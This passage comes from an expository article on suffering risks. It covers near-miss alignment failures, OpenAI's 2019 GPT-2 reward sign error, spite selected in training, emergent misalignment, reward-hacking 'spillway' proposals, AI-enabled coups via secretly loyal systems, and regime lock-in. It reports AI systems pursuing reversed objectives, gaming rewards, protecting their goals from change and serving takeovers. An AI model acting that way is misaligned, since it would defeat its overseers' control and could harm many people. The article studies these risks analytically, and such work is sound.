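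*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) addresses part of this problem. It studies commitments that others can check afterwards by observing what the players do, using the example of two countries disputing a seaway opened by melting ice. Such checks help only if breaking a commitment has consequences, and an agent powerful enough to cause an s-risk might have little to fear from those consequences.

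## AI systems that might aim at suffering

An AI system could end up with goals that nobody intended. Researchers call such a system misaligned, and alignment is the effort to prevent this. Much of the writing on misaligned AI is about extinction, a risk that almost any mistaken goal could pose if the system were powerful enough. Whether a misaligned system poses an agential s-risk depends on what its mistaken goal is.

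### Why most mistaken goals would be indifferent

Most writers expect a misaligned AI to be indifferent to suffering. DiGiovanni, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, follows Bostrom in arguing that an agent could have any of an enormous range of goals, most of which have nothing to do with suffering. The standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. It might cause suffering as a by-product or threaten to cause it, but it would not value suffering itself.

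This argument treats a mistaken goal as random. But developers train AI systems on human writing and reward them for behaviour that people like, so a failed attempt at alignment may still leave a system whose goals concern people and their feelings. Nobody knows how much this raises the chance that a system will aim to cause suffering.

### Near misses

An AI that is supposed to prevent suffering needs some representation of what suffering is, unlike a paperclip maximiser. If an error reverses the AI's aim to prevent suffering, it already has the information it needs to find terrible outcomes. This near-miss argument implies that an almost successful attempt at alignment could be worse than a complete failure.

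Tomasik gives two examples on his website, Reducing Suffering. In the first, SignFlip, an AI has a function *V* that perfectly represents human values and scores every possible future. People tell the AI to maximise *V*, but a cosmic ray flips a sign and it maximises −*V* instead, so it brings about the worst future it can. A programmer could cause the same reversal by leaving out a minus sign. Tomasik calls this a toy example, and he assumes only for the sake of argument that humanity has a single coherent set of values.

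In the second scenario, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but its idea of a happy mind is slightly wrong, and the minds it creates suffer from depression and other illnesses. Tomasik expects much less suffering here than in SignFlip, because the AI isn't trying to make anyone suffer. In Baumann's terms, this would be an incidental s-risk.

An AI could also learn the wrong values from people. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams, and they thought preventing those dreams was more important than preventing the pain. An AI that learned human values from history might give too much weight to views like this, or to the many traditions that have celebrated cruelty.

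Small errors already do this kind of damage. During the 2016 American presidential election, an aide to Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman asked a colleague whether an email telling the chairman to change his password was genuine. The colleague meant to call it "illegitimate" but typed "legitimate", and attackers got into the account. Tomasik points out that a gibberish reply would have done no harm.

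He also uses a rough calculation to show why even a very unlikely reversal might matter. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that an AI could create. An AI that opposes suffering could prevent at most that millionth, while a reversed one could add almost a million times as much. Giving an AI this goal would therefore do more harm than good on average if the chance of a reversal were above one in a million. If the default were a hundredth instead, the threshold would be one in a hundred.

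Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't conclude that concern for suffering is harmful. He is also unsure whether near misses are worse overall than other failures. The AI in MisconfiguredMinds might understand enough about human values to avoid the most extreme agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser would simulate minds in agony if that helped it make paperclips.

### The sign error of 2019

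A sign error at OpenAI once reversed the training of GPT-2, a language model that is now obsolete. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues were training it to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way, as described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). People chose the best of four continuations, and a second model learned to predict their choices and gave better continuations a higher score, called a reward. A penalty kept GPT-2 from drifting too far from natural language.

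With this set-up, the ideal trained model writes continuation *y* after passage *x* with a probability proportional to:

ρ(*y*|*x*) · *e*^(*r*(*x*,*y*)/β)

Here ρ is the probability that the original model would write the continuation, *r* is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write two continuations, and *r*/β is 1 for the better one and −1 for the worse one. The trained model will write the better one *e*² times as often as the worse one, or about 7 times. If only the sign of *r* flips, it will write the worse one about 7 times as often, and its text will still be fluent.

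The researchers introduced a bug while reorganising their code, and it flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The penalty was presumably flipped twice and so kept its original effect, because the model kept writing natural language while seeking low ratings. The instructions had told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the passage. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop the training, much as a worker at Toyota can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

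The case is good evidence that a reversed system can produce more than nonsense, but much weaker evidence about s-risks. The model had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), according to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), and it only continued short passages. "Bad" meant whatever people were instructed to reject. Nothing suggests that the model wanted anyone to suffer, would have kept its new aim through further training, or could have hidden it.

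### Whether a reversal would go unnoticed

Whatever values today's AI systems have are spread across a very large number of parameters, not written out as a *V* with a single sign in front of it. Flipping the sign of one parameter would usually change little, so the cosmic-ray version of SignFlip is hard to take literally. But the reward that developers use in training does have a sign, and the error at OpenAI occurred there.

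Developers might also catch the error. In *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, a forum discussion of the OpenAI case, one commenter considers an AI that starts with no knowledge and trains on the opposite of its intended objective. The commenter puts the chance that it kills everyone before anybody notices at less than one in a million, and says it would probably fail to learn anything. After reading this reply, another participant lowered an earlier guess of about 1 in 3,000 by a factor of ten. These are informal guesses about a bug that leads to catastrophe, based only on the commenters' experience and one known case.

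The lower figure also applies only to a system that starts from nothing. GPT-2 had learned to write before the researchers began rewarding it, so the reversed version was fluent. The first commenter accepts that a sign error would be more plausible if developers inserted an explicit goal into a system that was already very capable, but doubts that anyone will build AI that way. Language models fall between the two cases because they first learn a great deal about the world, and developers then shape their behaviour gradually.

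Anyone who read the output of the reversed GPT-2 would have known that something was wrong. But if an AI filled computers with slightly misconfigured minds, its developers might see nothing unusual, because there is no agreed way to tell what a digital mind feels, if it feels anything.

Tomasik suggests simple precautions such as error-correcting memory, routine sanity checks, and having separate teams each specify the goal. Sotala and Gloor describe a more radical proposal from Yudkowsky, in which developers would never give an AI a complete representation of human values. The AI would then lack the information to identify outcomes that people consider worse than death, so reversing its goal would not direct it towards them. However, it may also be worse at recognising such outcomes in order to prevent them.

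### Selection for spite

An AI could also become hostile without a bug if its training rewarded hostility. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) defines an agent as spiteful if, under at least some conditions, it wants to frustrate others' preferences as an end in itself.

Evolutionary game theory, which studies how competition favours some strategies over others, offers a reason to expect this. Natural selection depends on how well an individual does compared with its rivals, so harming a rival can pay even if the individual gains nothing directly. Suppose an act costs the agent 1 point and takes 10 points from one rival, in a group of *N*. The other members lose 10/(*N* − 1) points on average, so the agent's lead over them changes by 10/(*N* − 1) − 1:

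| Size of the group | Change in the agent's lead |
|---|---|
| 2 | +9 |
| 6 | +1 |
| 11 | 0 |
| 101 | −0.9 |

Harming a rival is more worthwhile in a small group because the agent captures much of the relative benefit. In a large group, most of the benefit goes to bystanders, who gain on the victim without giving anything up. Group size matters less if one act can hurt everybody else. An agent that gave up 1 point to make every rival lose 10 would improve its lead by 9 in a group of any size.

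The result carries over to AI training only if developers select agents by rank and the agents can lower each other's scores. A tournament that keeps only the winner from a shared environment meets both conditions. If developers select on absolute scores instead, an agent that lowers another's score loses a point and gains nothing. Ranking alone isn't enough, because a model that answers test questions by itself can't make other models answer worse.

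Macé and colleagues suggest that spite could benefit an agent in another way, by making its threats believable, so training might favour agents that want to hurt anyone who resists. Training could also fail to limit how harshly agents punish. Suppose two agents cooperate because each would respond to a single betrayal by punishing the other forever. If neither betrays the other, the punishment never happens, so training never corrects its severity.

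Selection for harmful behaviour need not produce a wish to harm. An agent that wins by sabotaging its rivals may care only about winning, in which case it would stop if sabotage no longer helped. Even a spiteful agent might be satisfied with beating its opponents. It would contribute to an s-risk only if it made other beings suffer by frustrating their preferences.

Macé and colleagues aren't confident that anyone can predict which goals a misaligned AI will have, or that reducing spite in training will reduce it in the finished system. But some of their proposed precautions seem easy to adopt, such as selecting on absolute performance and replacing zero-sum games. They acknowledge that an AI seen as less spiteful may get worse deals from competitors, though they expect this effect to be small.

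### Hostility learned from human text

Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including threats, revenge fantasies and villains' speeches. DiGiovanni suggests that an AI might imitate people's vengeful tendencies, and cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023 as an example. Macé and colleagues add that people who demonstrate behaviour for an AI to copy may retaliate even when it doesn't benefit them, or treat a negotiation as a fight over a fixed amount when both sides could gain.

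Hostility can also spread from one part of a model's behaviour to others. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can make it misaligned across a broad range of questions, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, tried to avoid this by changing the learning schedule for one narrow task. They found no strong case in which a changed schedule let the model learn the task at least as well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

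Fine-tuning also changed the activity inside the network in moderately to highly similar ways on the training prompts and the test questions. This suggests that the model had changed in a fairly general way and hadn't just memorised bad answers to one kind of prompt.

A general change in behavior does not amount to a lasting goal. Zhang and colleagues report that the misalignment varied across questions, and that they could predict detailed differences in alignment from the model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning. This fits the idea that fine-tuning brings out existing tendencies, more for some questions than others. If the model had acquired a single goal of harming people, its answers would probably be more consistent, although it might hide the goal on some questions.

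Hostile words are weak evidence of a goal because a language model can write a villain's lines without having the villain's goals. Better evidence would be a model that kept working towards harm across different tasks, even when this lowered its score or nobody had prompted it to be hostile. DiGiovanni argues that an AI with real goals would tend to protect them from change, because it would judge any change by the goals it already had. A model whose character shifts after a little fine-tuning doesn't seem to have goals it can protect this way, though more capable systems might.

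The same malleability gives developers a chance to remove hostile traits. One unexpected method is to deliberately make a model's persona evil during training so that it is less evil afterwards. PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil* describes this method, which comes from a paper by the Anthropic Fellows Program, a research programme at the AI company Anthropic. But a model that behaves well in tests may still show the trait in situations unlike the tests, so researchers need ways to tell whether the trait is gone.

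Developers could also try to choose which flaws a model ends up with. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes that if flawed training teaches a model to get high scores in ways its developers didn't intend, they should steer it towards a harmless form of reward-seeking rather than a more dangerous motive. Such an AI would still be misaligned and might cause suffering as a by-product, but it would have no reason to seek suffering for its own sake.

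## Control, restraint and opposing motives

An agent that wants others to suffer, or doesn't care whether they do, can cause an s-risk only if it gains control of enough resources and keeps that control while others try to stop it. This applies to a hostile AI system as much as to a person, but the evidence about people is much better, because historians have recorded who held power and what they did with it.

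### Who rises to power

Few people are sadists, but rulers may not be a random sample of humanity. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) define malevolent people as those with very high levels of at least some Dark Tetrad traits, and suggest that they "might even be overrepresented" among business, military and political leaders. Narcissistic and Machiavellian people often crave power and fame, so they are more likely to compete for leadership. Their traits may also help them win, particularly in unstable states and dictatorships, where anyone reluctant to murder rivals or betray friends is at a disadvantage.

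The evidence consists of psychological research on managers and politicians and a list of dictators who seem to have had the traits, including Hitler, Stalin, Mao, Pol Pot and Saddam Hussein. The list can't establish over-representation, because it leaves out rulers who lacked the traits. Althaus and Baumann themselves name Atatürk, Lee Kuan Yew and Marcus Aurelius as autocrats with relatively beneficial policies. They also accept that historians and journalists may notice cruelty in leaders who caused great harm and overlook it in leaders who did more good.

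Malevolent people could be over-represented among rulers and still be a small minority of them. This would be the case if, for example, they made up 1% of the population and 5% of rulers.

Some political scientists explain repression with little reference to personality. In *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that a dictator survives by rewarding the small group whose support he needs, such as generals and party officials, at everybody else's expense. Repression can then be a sensible policy for anyone in his position, and even a kinder dictator might have to use it or lose power.

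Data on torture give this view some support. The political scientist James Vreeland found that between 1985 and 1996, dictatorships that allowed several parties had slightly higher rates of torture than those that didn't. This might be expected if torture is mostly a way to police dissent, since people with some room to dissent may test the limits. If it mostly expressed the ruler's personality, there might be more of it where the ruler had banned all opposition. But the gap was less than a third of a standard deviation, so personality could still explain much of the variation, and the period excludes Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

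Althaus and Baumann reply by comparing leaders who shared an ideology. Khrushchev and Gorbachev were Marxist-Leninists like Stalin, but did far less harm. This comparison is suggestive, though the Soviet Union had also changed by the time they governed it. Althaus and Baumann also cite better evidence, a study by the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken of leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents. The timing of these deaths was roughly random, so changes that followed them were probably due to the change of leader. Economic growth changed after these deaths, mainly in autocracies. The study didn't measure cruelty, but its result suggests that a leader's character matters most when institutions do little to constrain it.

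Voters and officials might keep malevolent people out of power if they could recognise them. Chamberlain trusted Hitler for too long, and Truman thought Stalin would stand by his agreements. Althaus and Baumann expect the most dangerous people to be those with enough self-control to avoid arrest and diagnosis. They want researchers to develop tests that are hard to fool, which employers and governments could use much as they now use security clearances. They also warn that a government could abuse such tests by declaring its opponents psychopaths.

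### How AI could concentrate power

Coup plotters have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes how AI could remove this need. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. The developers of an AI system could give it a secret loyalty to themselves, which would spread to every army and ministry that used it. Or a small group could keep the most capable systems for itself and use them to plan and carry out a takeover.

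Anyone ambitious enough might attempt an AI-enabled coup, whether or not they were cruel. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that AI could allow coups with little bloodshed, which would attract people who would never have joined a violent one. It suggests that fanatical and malevolent people might be only somewhat more likely than others to attempt a coup, but would differ more in what they did after winning.

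Fanatics also have serious weaknesses. They fall out with possible allies, and dogma can damage their science. Nazi Germany's nuclear programme failed partly because the regime rejected "Jewish physics", and Jewish scientists who had fled to democracies helped to defeat the regime. Althaus and co-authors add that liberal democracies produce about 75% of world economic output. But these disadvantages take time to matter, and a group that used AI to seize power quickly might win before they did.

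### Lock-in

A regime would have to last far longer than ten years to cause suffering on the scale of an s-risk, unless technology had greatly increased the number of victims. Most of the worst regimes of the past century ended either when their leader died and less extreme successors took over, as with Stalin and Mao, or when foreign armies overthrew them, as with the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. According to Althaus and co-authors, internal protest has never brought down one of the most totalitarian, fanatical regimes, although non-violent movements have ended many other governments.

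Advanced technology could prevent both the death of a ruler and the overthrow of a regime. A ruler who could stop ageing, or who lived on as a brain emulation, might never die. If the regime governed the whole world, there would be no foreign army to overthrow it. AI systems could also watch the population closely enough to stop any rebellion before it started. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill considers longer lives and AI-run institutions among several ways in which early decisions could shape the very long run. An AI system doesn't age, and its owners can copy it exactly, so institutions run by AI could enforce the same rules for far longer than a line of human officials.

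Althaus and Baumann argue that permanent rule by a malevolent dictator would be an s-risk because nobody would be left to restrain the dictator's sadism. Their example is a Hitler or Stalin with an AI that reliably obeyed him. Such an AI would be working as its owner intended, so solving the alignment problem would not help.

It is uncertain whether anyone could make a regime this stable. Its AI systems might fail or turn against it, the ruler's values might change over thousands of years, and factions might form among copies of the same mind. Lock-in can also preserve good values. A locked-in constitution that protected every sentient being, for example, would reduce s-risks for as long as it lasted.

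### One ruler or many

Concentrating power changes how the risk is distributed, even if it leaves the average the same. Suppose that one potential ruler in 100 wants others to suffer. If one ruler chosen at random controls everything, there is a 1% chance that this ruler has that motive. If 100 rulers chosen at random each control an equal share, there is a 63% chance that at least one has the motive, but such rulers would probably control only 1% of the total. In both cases, rulers with this motive control 1% of the total on average.

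If one of 100 rulers is cruel, the other 99 can pressure him, bargain with him or invade, though he can also threaten them. With a single ruler, everyone depends on his character. The chance that he is cruel is higher than 1% if ruthless people are especially good at winning outright control.

Power may well stay divided. Althaus and co-authors cite a forecast on the prediction platform Metaculus that gives a 74% chance of a world with several powers after transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes society). They find this only partly reassuring, because fanatics who permanently held 1% of the universe within humanity's reach could still cause astronomical suffering.

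### Torres's doomsday button

Torres (2016), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, showed that a small group could make catastrophe likely even if each member is unlikely to cause it. Suppose that 500 people out of 10 billion have access to a button that would destroy the world, and each has a 1% chance of pressing it by accident in any decade. The chance that none of them presses it in a decade is 0.99^500, which is less than 1%, so the chance of destruction is about 99%.

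The result depends heavily on the 1%:

| Chance that each person presses the button in a decade | Chance that at least one of 500 does |
|---|---|
| 1% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 39% |
| 0.01% | 5% |
| 0.001% | 0.5% |

The calculation also assumes that the 500 people act independently. If they all used the same well-designed safety catch, for example, their accidents would be linked and the total chance could be much lower.

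A 1% chance is more plausible for an accident than for deliberate destruction. Torres thinks most terrorists would not want to destroy the world, because their political goals depend on humanity surviving. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have won Northern Ireland by killing everyone. The exceptions might be what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. If one person in a million belonged to this group, the chance that at least one of 500 randomly chosen people did would be 0.05%. But if ten million people had the means to destroy civilisation, about ten of them would belong to the group.

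Bostrom distinguishes this danger from one in which ordinary people have strong incentives to do harm. He writes that it would not be very alarming if a handful of actors were able to launch a nuclear first strike and only one in a million actors would choose to. It would be alarming if striking first were the best way to survive, because then most of them might do it.

The economist Robin Hanson questions whether small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a reply to Bostrom, he says he has yet to see a data series showing such a trend for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, computer hacking or financial crashes. The absence of a trend so far would weaken any argument that small groups are already becoming steadily more dangerous, but it would not rule out a sudden change, which Bostrom's urn is meant to illustrate.

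### Why suffering is different from destruction

Torres's calculation works because one press of the button is enough and nobody can undo the result. But someone usually has to keep large-scale suffering going, which gives others time to intervene.

Suppose again that 500 people each have a 1% chance per decade, but now it is the chance of starting a project that makes others suffer. On average, five projects will start every decade. How much suffering results depends on how quickly others stop them:

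| Chance that others stop a project in a given year | Average duration | Chance that it lasts a century |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 years | 1 in 5 billion |
| 2% | 50 years | 13% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 90% |

Projects start all the time in the first row but almost none lasts, while in the last row a single project could outlive dozens of generations. Having fewer people who might start a project would help in either case, but no plausible reduction would help as much as moving from the last row to the first. Lock-in therefore matters much more for suffering than for destruction.

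Some processes might sustain themselves, and the button is a better comparison for these. If people introduced wild animals to a planet where they could survive, the animals would reproduce without further help. A machine that gathered its own energy and built copies of itself could also continue after its makers had died or changed their minds. One decision or mistake might be enough to start such a process, but it would take time to grow, so others could stop it if they noticed early and could reach it.

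### Law and punishment

In the threshold model, 111 agents act when the cost is 5. Suppose that anyone who acts now also faces an expected penalty, which is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of receiving it. An expected penalty of 60 could be a 30% chance of losing 200. It raises the total cost to 65, so the 100 agents who value the result at only 10 drop out, and 11 remain:

| Expected penalty | Who would still act | Total |
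|---|---|---|
| 0 | Everyone who values the result at 10 or more | 111 |
| 60 | Everyone who values it at 100 or more | 11 |
| 200 | The agent who values it at 1,000 | 1 |
| 1,000 | Nobody | 0 |

A moderate penalty undoes all the extra danger from the cost falling from 50 to 5. But each further reduction in danger needs a much larger penalty, and the people hardest to deter are those who want the result most. The apocalyptic residual is an extreme case, since by definition its members will accept severe consequences for themselves, so only prevention can stop them.

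The expected penalty also depends on the agent's power. If the agent who values the result at 1,000 is a head of state, he may control the courts, and his expected penalty may be close to zero. Someone without power who wanted the same thing would face the full 60.

Penalties should work best against people who cause suffering as a by-product, because most of them gain only a little from it. But lawmakers have to want to impose them. Many governments protected slavery by law for centuries, and today most farmed animals have little legal protection. Digital minds might have even less, because nobody could be sure that they can suffer.

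Democracies seem to restrain at least some kinds of cruelty. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes 60% of the deaths from mass violence since 1800 to totalitarian regimes, 30% to other authoritarian regimes, and less than 3% to democracies. Democracies were rare for much of that period, which must explain part of the gap. The count also excludes animals.

In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, readers argued about what else such figures leave out. Replying to examples of atrocities that democracies supported, one co-author argues that officials had to hide these operations from the legislature and the public because they violated the system's own principles, and that a free press, independent courts and elections later help to correct such failures. A critic calls this a "no true Scotsman" argument, since communists can also say that their leaders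 betrayed their principles. The point about correction is stronger than the one about principles because people can check whether those institutions exist. But correction can come too late for the victims, and it depends on people finding out and enough of them caring, which are both doubtful when the victims can't vote or speak.

### Surveillance as a safeguard and a danger

Bostrom lists four ways a civilisation could protect itself from a technology that makes mass destruction easy: restricting technological development, changing people's motives so that hardly anyone wants to use the technology, setting up extremely effective policing, and setting up effective global government. He thinks the first two have only limited promise. For some inventions, he argues, adequate policing would require constant surveillance of the whole world.

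The same measures could make s-risks worse. A government that could detect anyone building a weapon at home could also detect anyone planning to resist it. Whether a powerful state seems desirable therefore depends partly on whether one worries more about destruction by individuals or about suffering under a permanent dictatorship. Projects that would cause an s-risk are likely to be large, so detecting them may require less surveillance of private life than detecting weapons made at home. Inspecting large computing sites, for example, would leave people far more freedom than monitoring every home.

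### Defences that protect the cruel

Nobody can arrest the government of a powerful state, so only its own people or other states can restrain it. Other states can threaten war, cut off trade or offer something in return for better behaviour. The strong defences that worry Baumann would take away the option of threatening war.

North Korea, for example, has an economy of only about $30 billion, according to Althaus and co-authors. They argue that it has been able to abuse its own people partly because it can threaten enormous damage to any country that intervenes.

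Strong defences also have the advantage of preventing cruel regimes from conquering others. If every ruler is safe from attack, a cruel ruler with 1% of the world's resources keeps that 1% but can't seize more. If attack is easy, his neighbours may remove him, or he may take what they have. Which situation is better depends on who would win. The side with more allies and better science has a good chance, but authoritarian states put more effort into weapons. Full democracies spend about 40% less on their armed forces than authoritarian regimes do, according to a figure cited by Althaus and co-authors.

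Technology can also change the balance between attack and defence. Bostrom explains that by the mid-1960s the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a surprise attack, partly because their missile submarines were almost impossible to find. He imagines an invention that makes submarines easy to track, so that neither side can count on retaliating and each has a reason to strike first. Deterrence that protects people from cruel neighbours in the future could fail in the same way.

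Even when other countries could intervene, they may not want to. Many people value national independence, fear seeming like colonisers, or don't want to pay for a distant war. Governments may also need a cruel regime's help against a common enemy, as the Allies needed Stalin's in the Second World War. If the victims were digital, outsiders could also say they weren't sure anyone was suffering.

### More people want happiness

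Optimists point out that people with good motives far outnumber those with bad ones. In the ninth chapter of *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that people often do good things because they are good, but rarely do bad things because they are bad, since most harm is a side effect of pursuing other goals. As people become better able to get what they want, many will probably use some of their resources to make others happy, and very few to make others suffer.

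Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz make a similar argument in *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive* (2018). They add that even weak concern for others could do much good if technology made it easy to act on.

This argument would be less reassuring if suffering were much easier to create than happiness. Human experience might suggest that it is, since the worst pains seem more intense than the best pleasures. A plausible evolutionary explanation is that an animal can lose its whole future in a few seconds by being injured, but no single meal or mating brings a comparable gain. Designers of digital minds would not be bound by this history. In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), the researcher Carl Shulman argues that there is no general reason to expect a unit of computation to produce more pain than pleasure. His claim is about what would be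 possible, and nobody can measure pain or pleasure in a machine.

Suppose that 100 agents have equal resources. Sixty use them only for themselves, 39 create happy minds and one creates minds that suffer. If both kinds of mind require the same resources, there will be 39 happy minds for each suffering one. If suffering minds required only a tenth as much, there would still be about four happy minds for each of them. Deliberate creation alone would make suffering outweigh happiness only if motives were much more evenly balanced or the difference in required resources were much greater.

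However, a favourable ratio doesn't prevent an s-risk. If these agents created 10²⁰ minds in total and the ratio was 39 to one, then 2.5 × 10¹⁸ of them would suffer, about 300 million times the number of people alive today.

The 39 benevolent agents would do more to reduce s-risks by stopping the malevolent one than by creating happy minds. Whether they would stop it depends on the defences and penalties already discussed, and on whether they cared enough about its victims to act.

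Retribution complicates MacAskill's distinction between good and bad motives, because people who want to punish wrongdoers usually think they are doing good. Althaus argues in *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* that fanatics might still think so after a "long reflection", a proposed period in which humanity would think carefully about its values before doing anything irreversible. The optimists' estimates therefore need to be based on how many people mean well towards everybody, including wrongdoers.

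### Paying for prevention

Weak compassion could achieve a lot if people could pool it. In the earlier example, a producer saves $30 by using a method that causes suffering. If 1,000 strangers would each pay 10 cents to prevent it, they could raise $100. They could pay the producer $40 to switch to the harmless method, and everyone would be better off, including the producer.

A bargain might work even with someone who wanted the suffering for its own sake. If a sadist valued it at 100 units and the objectors valued preventing it at 1,000, they could offer him 200 to give it up. Many malevolent people care mostly about wealth and status, so they might accept. In a very rich future, the price could be a tiny fraction of what compassionate people owned.

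Several things could prevent such a deal. The strangers have to know about the suffering and be able to check that it has stopped. Each of them would rather let the others pay, so somebody has to organise the payments or raise a tax. A willingness to pay also gives people who never wanted to cause suffering a reason to claim that they do, which would turn the bargain into extortion. The producer in the example is a safer partner than the sadist in this respect, because his costs show that he has his own reason to use the harmful method.

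Fanatics may refuse to bargain, whatever they are offered. Althaus and co-authors argue that fanatics see compromise over sacred values as betrayal. Someone who believes that justice requires eternal punishment might find selling a pardon as wrong as most people find selling a child.

Two essays that MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse wrote for Forethought in 2025 are more cautious than MacAskill's book about how well the future will go by default. *No Easy Eutopia* argues that a nearly ideal future is a narrow target, because a civilisation could get most things right and still lose most of the possible value through one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating digital minds. *Convergence and Compromise* doubts that everyone will come to accept and act on the right values. It is more hopeful about trade between groups with different values, but warns that threats and extreme concentration of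 power could spoil this. A future could fall far short of ideal without containing vast suffering, so these essays don't refute the claim that few people want others to suffer. But they give reason to doubt that a rich and well-meaning civilisation will deal with every serious problem.

### Indifference, conflict and unequal power

The optimists' argument is stronger against deliberate cruelty than against indifference. Most people wish farmed animals no harm, but this has not stopped factory farming. In the example, the 60 agents who use their resources only for themselves might run vast numbers of digital workers without asking whether the workers suffer. If the workers do suffer, those agents could cause far more suffering than the sadist. Prevention that took few resources would help, provided that the agents cared a little and knew the workers could suffer.

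In a conflict, one side can exploit the other's compassion by threatening to hurt strangers unless it yields. Conflict can also reward people with fewer scruples. Althaus and co-authors note that a fanatic's threats are more believable than a moderate leader's, and that brutal experiments on people have not so far given any regime a large advantage. But they suggest that a future regime might gain a great deal by exploiting digital minds as harshly as was profitable. A kinder competitor would then have to find a harmless method that was equally productive, accept slower growth or copy the regime.

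Unequal power can make the number of well-meaning people irrelevant. If the 100 agents have equal resources, the 39 who want happiness can pool theirs to outbid or restrain the sadist. If one agent controls everything, the others have nothing to offer it and no way to punish it. Any restraint would then depend on that agent's own compassion. An otherwise indifferent ruler who slightly disliked suffering might still choose a harmless method if doing so required almost no sacrifice, but a sadist or a convinced retributivist would have no reason to.

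## How likely writers think it is

Few writers have given a numerical estimate of the overall probability of an s-risk. Most compare it with the probability of human extinction. Sotala and Gloor say the two probabilities are comparable. Daniel says s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. DiGiovanni, in the Center on Long-Term Risk's guide, says the worst s-risks "seem much less likely" than extinction.

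These judgements conflict less than they seem to, because DiGiovanni means only the worst cases, while Sotala and Gloor also count futures in which a small fraction of a huge population suffers. Far less has to go wrong to produce such a future than to make most of a civilisation miserable.

The comparisons are also vague. None specifies a period, although estimates of extinction risk often cover a single century and an s-risk could begin much later. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that people who had examined existential risk typically put the total for this century at 10–20%, and that such estimates rely heavily on subjective judgement. If those figures are used for extinction risk, and "comparable" means within a factor of three, the probability of an s-risk is between about 3% and 60%.

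Sotala and Gloor don't calculate their comparison. The body of their paper supports the weaker claim that several kinds of s-risk have a reasonable probability of happening.

Daniel argues that s-risks need no technology beyond what people worried about AI already expect, so anyone who takes AI extinction seriously but dismisses s-risks has to explain why. One possible explanation is that most of Daniel's examples require digital minds that can suffer and an AI with some use for them, while extinction requires neither. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI takes over, a 50% chance that digital minds can suffer, and a 20% chance that the AI would then create vast numbers that did. The chance of all three is 1%, a tenth of the chance of a takeover.

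Daniel thinks it very unlikely that anyone will create an AI whose ultimate goal is suffering, and he considers evil intent "a tiny part" of what people should worry about. He worries more about accidents and conflicts. In one of his examples, the first sentient AIs can't use written language, so people make them suffer without noticing. DiGiovanni similarly calls deliberate cruelty an unlikely goal for any given agent, though the chance that at least one agent has it grows with the number of agents.

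No published survey seems to have asked experts how likely an s-risk is, and the few available numbers are informal guesses. *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* includes an estimate of about 1 in 30,000 for a reversed goal, with a possible error of a factor of ten either way. In a separate online discussion, a commenter guessed, without showing any working, that s-risks are about 100 times less likely than existential risks. Bostrom's estimate of 10–20% for existential risk would then imply 0.1–0.2% for s-risks.

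More research may not bring such guesses together. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* calls a probability canonical if it stays stable across reasonable scientific frameworks, given the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical because astronomers keep collecting data on orbits that lead all reasonable frameworks to similar estimates. Nobody collects comparable data on s-risks, so two careful people could disagree by a factor of 100 without either having made a mistake.

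### Multiplying the steps

One way to produce a number is to multiply the probabilities of the steps an s-risk requires. Here is an example for a deliberate s-risk, with invented figures:

- The chance that the capability ever exists is 0.5.
- If it does, the chance that a powerful actor has the motive is 0.1.
- If both are true, the chance that this actor gains control without effective opposition is 0.1.
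- If all of that happens, the chance that the actor causes suffering on an astronomical scale is 0.2.

The chance of the whole sequence is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

Each figure should be the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. For instance, if cruel people are unusually good at seizing power, the right figure for control is the chance that a cruel person gains it. Using the chance for an average politician would make the answer too low.

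An error in any step carries through in full:

| Assumption | Result |
|---|---|
| Motive and control both 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Motive 0.01, control 0.1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Motive and control both 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Motive certain, control 0.1 | 1 in 100 |
| Motive and control both certain | 1 in 10 |

The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of 10,000, although only two of the four figures have changed.

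With this much uncertainty, the average can be far from the typical value. If motive is equally likely to be 0.01, 0.1 or 1, and so is control, the middle result of the nine combinations is still 1 in 1,000, but the average is about 14 in 1,000. Roughly four fifths of that average comes from the one combination in which motive and control are both certain.

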